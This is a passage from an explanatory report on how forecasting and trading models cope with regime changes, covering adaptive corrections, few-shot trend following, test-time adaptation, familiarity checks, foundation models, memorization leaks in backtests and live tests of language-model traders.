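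Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of shares, using a standard volatility model refitted to the last 1,250 trading days. They examined 12 shares and showed results for four where ordinary intervals clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis. The adaptive intervals' coverage, averaged over 500 days at a time, stayed close to 90% throughout. That average could still hide a bad spell, because intervals that missed on 50 days in a row and on none of the other 450 would also have 90% coverage. A trader would probably have had the largest losses in those 50 days.

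### Overreacting to noise and forgetting the old regime

Adapting to a temporary change can also cause errors. If a power plant breaks down for one day and raises the price by 42 dollars, the original model is wrong only on that day. With an intercept correction, the forecast is 42 dollars too low that day and 42 dollars too high the next. With a gain of 0.2, the forecast is 8.4 dollars too high the next day, 6.7 dollars too high the day after, and so on. These later errors also add up to 42 dollars, but are spread over several weeks.

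The gain therefore has to balance speed after a real change against accuracy the rest of the time. The table uses the same 5-dollar noise as before.

| Gain | Typical error in a calm market | Error left one day after a 42-dollar shift | Error left after five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.06 | 39.9 | 32.5 |
| 0.2 | 5.27 | 33.6 | 13.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.77 | 21.0 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 |

On the day of a jump, nobody can be sure whether it will last. If similar jumps have lasted in 30% of cases and vanished the next day in the rest, the correction with the lowest expected squared error is 30% of the jump, or 12.6 dollars. That correction will be off by 29.4 dollars if the jump lasts and by 12.6 dollars if it doesn't. Someone who can phone the plant and ask when it will be running again can make a much better correction.

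Ignoring extreme prices is risky. To protect their forecasts from freak prices, Sebastián and colleagues replace any price more than ten standard deviations from the recent mean with the recent median before they calculate the seven-day mean and spread. But with the gas prices of January 2026, electricity in the invented market would have cost 225 dollars on 23 January, about 13 standard deviations above the previous week's mean. The filter would have replaced this price with about 31 dollars, even though electricity would still have cost 185 dollars on the next trading day.

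A different problem arises when the old conditions return. After 60 days with gas at 9 dollars, a 60-day window contains no days at 3 dollars. If gas falls back to 3 dollars, the model has to relearn the old price from scratch, and ten days later its forecast is still wrong by 35 dollars, just as it was after the rise. If gas alternates between 3 and 9 dollars every 30 days, the window always holds 30 days of each. The forecast is then always 52 dollars and always wrong by 21, even though the model has been trained on both regimes many times.

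A firm can avoid this by keeping its old models. If it stores the version that forecasts 31 dollars and the one that forecasts 73, the fixed-share rule can move nearly all the weight from one to the other after a single day of large errors. The switch is as fast as an intercept correction but adds little noise in calm periods. It works only for regimes the firm has already seen, and each stored version takes a little weight from the best one. Without gas as an input, the combination still misses the first day of every change.

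## Models trained to adapt, and large pre-trained models in new conditions

A network can also learn from many past changes how strongly to respond to a new one. In the invented power market, it might learn to correct its forecast by 30% of each price jump, which is the best correction when 30% of jumps last. If 90% of jumps last in the next regime, the learned correction has five times the expected squared error of the best correction for that regime. Such a network no longer needs prices to stay the same, but it still depends on the tacit assumption that new changes resemble those in its training data.

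### Trend following with examples from the past

Few-shot learning means training a network to handle a new situation using only a few examples. Wood, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Few-Shot Learning Patterns in Financial Time-Series for Trend-Following Strategies*, applied it to 50 futures contracts on shares, bonds, currencies and commodities. The best version of their network, X-Trend, works as follows:

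1. A program divides past prices into stretches of up to three months, starting a new one where the price behaviour changes.
2. X-Trend draws ten of these stretches at random from the histories of all the contracts.
3. It compares the current market's recent price moves with each stretch and gives similar stretches more weight.
4. It combines summaries of the stretches, which include the returns that followed, and chooses a position between fully short and fully long.

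Step 3 is called attention. If s_i is the learned similarity score of stretch i, its weight is

e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_10))

If ten stretches are equally similar, each gets 10% of the weight. If one has a similarity score 2 points higher than the other nine, it gets 45%. When natural gas prices began a large fall in 2022, a version of the network gave the most weight to an earlier fall in the price of another commodity.

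The weights always add up to 100%, even if none of the stretches resembles the present. The records may also contain a close match that is not among the ten stretches the program drew.

Wood and colleagues tested the network on successive five-year periods from 1995 to 2023, each time training it only on earlier data. They focused mainly on 2018–2023, which included the pandemic and the start of the war in Ukraine.

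| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 2018–2023 | Sharpe ratio, 1995–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Always long | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Follow the direction of the past year's return | 0.23 | 1.01 |
| Similar network without past examples | 2.27 | 2.91 |
| X-Trend, best version | 2.70 | 3.11 |

The best version improved on the network without examples by 18.9% in 2018–2023. During the pandemic it fell by 26% from its peak instead of 34%, and recovered in 162 trading days instead of 254.

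However, that was the best of 27 versions. The median improvement was 5.6%, and five versions did worse than the network that used no past examples. Training that simpler network to forecast returns as well as choose positions raised its Sharpe ratio by 7.2%.

In a harder test, the researchers trained on 30 contracts and traded the other 20. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 0.47 in 2018–2023, compared with 0.14 for a network trained the same way but without examples. This suggests that some patterns carry over between markets, although all 50 contracts are well established.

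### The cost of adapting quickly

Wood and colleagues set trading costs to zero to measure predictive power alone. This favours networks that adapt quickly, because adapting requires trades that would normally incur costs. Three of the four researchers have since tested a different network with realistic costs. *DeePM* (Wood, Roberts and Zohren, 2026) simulates trading in 50 futures contracts over 2010–2025 and compares the network with simple rules and with the Momentum Transformer, an earlier neural trend follower from the same group.

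| Strategy | Average holding period, days | Sharpe ratio before costs | Sharpe ratio after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum Transformer, trained without costs | 4.0 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| DeePM | 7.1 | 1.29 | 0.93 |
| Follow the direction of the past year's return | 32.2 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

At an annual volatility of 10%, costs reduced the Momentum Transformer's annual return by about 5 percentage points and the simple rule's by about 0.6.

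These results are a reason to treat X-Trend as an early finding, although the researchers did not include it in the comparison. DeePM also differs from X-Trend in using what other markets are doing instead of past examples. The Momentum Transformer's Sharpe ratio for 2020–2025 was only about 0.65 even before costs, far below the figures above 2 in the earlier study. The two studies differ in their networks, test years and trading assumptions, so it is unclear what explains the gap.

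DeePM prepares for regime changes during training by giving extra weight to its worst periods. The program calculates a Sharpe ratio S_b for each of B periods and rewards the network for raising

−τ · ln[(1/B) · Σ e^(−S_b/τ)]

where a smaller τ puts more weight on the worst period. With the researchers' τ of 0.2 and Sharpe ratios of 2, 1 and −1, the result is −0.78, although the average is 0.67. Removing this term cut the Sharpe ratio after costs from 0.93 to 0.68. The worst periods still come from the past, though, so the network prepares only for kinds of trouble that have already occurred.

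In 2020–2025, DeePM's Sharpe ratio after costs was 0.79, compared with 0.37 for holding all the contracts. The difference in returns was 1.16 standard errors from zero, so it could be luck. *End-to-End Parametric Portfolio Policies for Cross-Asset Futures Timing* (2026) reports a similarly uncertain result for a transformer trained to trade futures. The transformer's return across all markets was statistically significant on its own, but not after a correction for testing seven groups of markets. A resampling test gave the transformer a 68% chance of beating a simple trend rule.

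### Updating a network after deployment

X-Trend's parameters stay fixed between training runs. Test-time adaptation keeps adjusting a network, or a small part added to it, while the network is in use.

The idea is common in image recognition, where new pictures arrive without labels. One well-known method, Tent, adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident. If the predictions are wrong, the updates can reinforce the mistakes. Niu and colleagues showed in 2023 that such a network can collapse and put every picture in the same class.

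Twelve hours into a 24-hour forecast, half of the actual values are already known. PETSA, the method in *Accurate Parameter-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (2025), learns first from these partial outcomes and later from the complete ones. It leaves the original forecaster unchanged and trains small correction layers that adjust its inputs and outputs.

It isn't clear that learning from partial outcomes helps. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that the newly observed values can also serve as inputs to the next forecast. In their tests, a new forecast made this way was generally more accurate than an old forecast adjusted with the same values. They therefore recommend learning only from forecasts whose outcomes are complete.

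In *Training on the Future*, Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026) tested PETSA and three similar methods with realistic delays. Nobody can fully score a forecast for the next 24 hours until those hours have passed, but some earlier evaluations let a method learn from all 24 values after one hour. This leak inflated the apparent gains of simple correction methods by up to 110%.

Without the leak, all four methods helped on one of five datasets, which contains readings taken every 15 minutes from power transformers. On the other four, no method significantly improved on the unadapted network by more than 0.5%, and at least one made the forecasts significantly worse. On hourly transformer data, where conditions changed a lot, every method that had a significant effect made the forecasts worse when delays were longer. None of the datasets was financial, and traders of slow strategies often wait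 longer for outcomes than these forecasters did.

In separate tests, Fentazi and colleagues compared simple gradient updates with recursive least squares, an old method that refits a linear correction after each outcome and gradually gives less weight to earlier data. The table shows mean squared errors for one linear forecasting model.

| Data | Best simple rule | No adaptation | Gradient updates, best settings | Recursive least squares |
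|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power transformers, hourly | 1.12 | 1.29 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| Power transformers, 15 minutes | 0.96 | 1.53 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Weather | 1.04 | 1.41 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Electricity use | 6.46 | 86.10 | 10.42 | 6.04 |
| Road traffic | 0.78 | 1.40 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The simple rules repeat either the latest value or the value from a day earlier. In the electricity data, adaptation cut the model's error by about nine-tenths, but a simple rule's error was also about nine-tenths lower than the unadapted model's. Adaptation looked so effective mostly because the original model was very bad.

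Fentazi and colleagues also reported gradient results only for the best settings, which they picked afterwards. They tried 12 settings for each combination of data and model, and between 3 and 11 of them diverged, with the updates making the errors grow out of control. Recursive least squares was safer, but some of its settings also failed badly on the two largest datasets, so the researchers used the median of six versions and the unadapted forecast.

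Instead of using the median, the program can use whichever version has recently been most accurate. When outcomes arrived late, this raised the error on the weather data to 10.52, over seven times the error without adaptation, because the program kept using a version after it had begun to fail. The fixed-share rule from the previous section would also react late if outcomes were delayed.

*A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) calls test-time adaptation "promising but delicate", which seems generous given these results.

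### Checking whether a market is familiar

Another approach is to stop a model from trading in conditions it doesn't know. Qin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *FineFT*, combined this with specialised trading agents for cryptocurrency futures. The agents learn by reinforcement learning, which means adjusting their actions according to the resulting profit or loss. The system has four parts:

1. **Specialised agents.** Each training example mainly updates the agent whose estimate of the result was already closest, so different agents become good at different markets.
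2. **Selection.** A program sorts past prices into five kinds of market, such as rising, falling and sideways, and keeps the most profitable agent for each kind.
3. **Familiarity check.** For each kind of market, a network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress about 300 market indicators into a few numbers and reconstruct them. It should reconstruct unfamiliar indicators badly.
4. **Fallback.** If recent indicators look unfamiliar to every autoencoder, a cautious rule takes over. It opens no new positions and closes an existing one only after a loss of 5%.

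If an autoencoder reconstructs today's indicators less accurately than 98% of the examples from its own kind of market, its familiarity score is 0.02. The program smooths each autoencoder's recent scores and switches to the cautious rule if the highest smoothed score is below a set threshold. Otherwise, it uses the agent for the best-matching market to trade.

Qin and colleagues tested the system on four cryptocurrencies over the last six months of 2023, using the previous 18 months for training and tuning. They assumed fivefold leverage and trading fees of 0.02%. For each currency, the table compares the system with the most profitable of 12 other methods.

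| Currency | FineFT, return | FineFT, largest fall | Best competitor, return | Same competitor, largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNB | 83.7% | 15.5% | 86.7% | 34.9% |
| Bitcoin | 76.9% | 23.5% | 33.4% | 42.6% |
| Polkadot | 18.4% | 21.9% | 220.4% | 32.4% |
| Ether | 39.1% | 17.0% | 48.7% | 48.3% |

FineFT had smaller losses than the most profitable competitor in all four markets but a higher return only in Bitcoin. Qin and colleagues write that FineFT had the lowest risk in all four. In their results, however, another method fell by only 4.7% in Polkadot and 6.1% in ether, though it lost money in both.

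The system made less money trading Bitcoin without the threshold, which is the best evidence for the familiarity check. In that test, the system used the cautious rule most of the time, and more often as the training data got older. A firm would therefore need to retrain such a system regularly, or the system would eventually stop opening positions.

The check's autoencoders use only the indicators, so, like any detector based on inputs, they also can't detect pure concept drift. Qin and colleagues define a market's "dynamic" as the relation between the indicators and later price moves, and say that current indicators can't show it. If only that relation changed, the check would pass control to an agent that is confident but wrong.

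Autoencoders may also fail to flag inputs that are unlike their training data. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues trained several kinds of generative network, including variational autoencoders, on photographs of animals and vehicles. The networks assigned higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to those photographs.

### Pre-trained forecasting models

A time-series foundation model is a large network trained on data from many fields, such as weather, sales and web traffic. It can forecast a new series without further training, on the assumption that patterns from other fields carry over. This would be useful after a regime change, when the market has produced little new data.

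Rahimikia, Ni and Wang tested foundation models from 2024 and 2025, including Chronos and TimesFM, on daily share returns in many countries. The models did poorly both as supplied and after further training on financial data. Similar networks trained only on financial data did considerably better, which suggests that the general training data were a large part of the problem.

The network's design can also be a problem. In *How do standard time series forecasting benchmarks translate to finance?*, Saly-Kaufmann, Wood and colleagues (2026) trained 16 kinds of network to trade futures, using 15 years of daily data. Several designs that do well on standard forecasting tests did worse than a simple formula that uses only the latest value. The best result came from a fairly simple network with the same two main components as X-Trend's baseline. The networks weren't pre-trained on other data, so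 the study doesn't show how a foundation model would do.

Developers often add artificial series to the training data to cover more conditions. This carries the same risk as the simulated data described earlier. Raman and colleagues warn that later training on real data may not correct what the network has learned from the artificial series.

### Backtests that include the answers

Large pre-trained models make backtests harder to trust, because the training data may cover the test period. The training data of a language model with a 2024 cutoff probably includes accounts of the 2020 oil crash. If a backtest has the model trade on a day in March 2020, limiting its input to news up to that day does not remove what it learned in training about April.

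Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found in 2025 that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, could reproduce many past values of share indices and economic statistics from memory. Instructing it to ignore anything after a given date did not reliably stop it from using memorized data.

Even a little memory can make a worthless strategy look excellent. Suppose a model remembers whether the market rose or fell on 10% of the test days and guesses on the rest. It is then right on

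10% + ½ · 90% = 55%

of days. If the market moves by the same amount every day, a strategy that is right this often has a Sharpe ratio of about 1.6. After the training cutoff, when there is nothing left to remember, its expected Sharpe ratio is zero. The drop would look like a regime change, but the strategy never worked.

A time-series foundation model has the same problem if its training data include the test series or closely related series from the same dates. Smaller models can also receive future information by accident. Wood and colleagues note that markets around the world close at different times, so a network that combines closing prices from the same date may use some that were not yet available when it had to trade.

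The cleanest remedy is to test only on data from after the model's training cutoff. *Large Language Models and Futures Price Factors in China* (2025) tested trading formulas that a GPT model had written for Chinese futures this way. The formulas performed about as well after the cutoff as before it, even with trading fees deducted. This is better evidence than an ordinary backtest, but it concerns fixed formulas that people can inspect. A language model that makes each trading decision itself might do worse.

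### Language models as traders

Many early studies of language-model traders covered a few well-known shares over a few months. In 2025, Li, Kim, Cucuringu and Ma built a test called FINSABER that covers two decades and more than 100 shares. On this test, the advantages that earlier studies had reported shrank considerably. The language-model traders were too cautious when the market was rising and took too much risk when it was falling.

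Much of the FINSABER test period came before the language models' training cutoffs, so the models' memory of that period should have helped the agents, which makes their weak results more convincing. But the agents, which included FinMem and FinAgent, were designed in 2023 and 2024 for GPT-4-generation models, so the results may not apply to models from 2026.

Later work has found a similar weakness in falling markets. *Learning to Trade Like an Expert* (2026) describes a language model given extra training in financial reasoning. The model returned 43.66% in rising markets but did worse than most of the comparison strategies in falling ones. Its ability to answer single trading questions also did not fully predict its trading results. Removing one part of the training hardly affected its answers but made its trading worse.

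*Regime-aware financial volatility forecasting via in-context learning* (2026) proposes giving a language model past examples that match the current level of volatility. Like X-Trend, this method depends on the past containing a useful match. It also needs a correct estimate of the current regime.

Models cannot have memorized the outcomes of live trading, but the live tests have been short. In autumn 2025 the company Nof1 gave six language models 10,000 dollars each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two weeks. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek V3.1 made money. The other four lost money, and GPT-5 lost more than half of its 10,000 dollars. LiveTradeBench, also from 2025, ran 21 models on live market data for 50 days. Models that ranked highly on a popular general leaderboard did not necessarily trade better.

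These tests are too short to identify good traders. After T years, a strategy's average return is expected to be S · √T standard errors above zero, where S is its true annualized Sharpe ratio. Even for an excellent strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2, the average return would be expected to be only 0.9 standard errors above zero after 50 trading days. Reaching two would take a year, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

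### Old prices and policies as assumptions

A training cutoff also fixes what a language model treats as normal. The training text of a model with a January 2026 cutoff would have included forecasts of cheap oil that assumed the Strait of Hormuz would stay open. If a trading agent using that model had treated 70 dollars as a normal price for Brent and bet on a fall on 28 August, when physical Brent was at 89.64 dollars, it would have been losing 24.62 dollars a barrel by 9 September.

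The rules a model learned in training can also go out of date. A model whose training ended in 2025 would advise a US bank to follow the 2011 guidance on model risk, which regulators replaced in April 2026.

The operator can give the model current prices, news and rules with each request, which helps with any change the operator knows about. But the model may still apply patterns from its training data to the new information, for example by treating a high price as temporary because earlier spikes were. The operator can test for this by changing one fact in the request, such as whether the strait is open, and checking whether the model's trading position changes sensibly.
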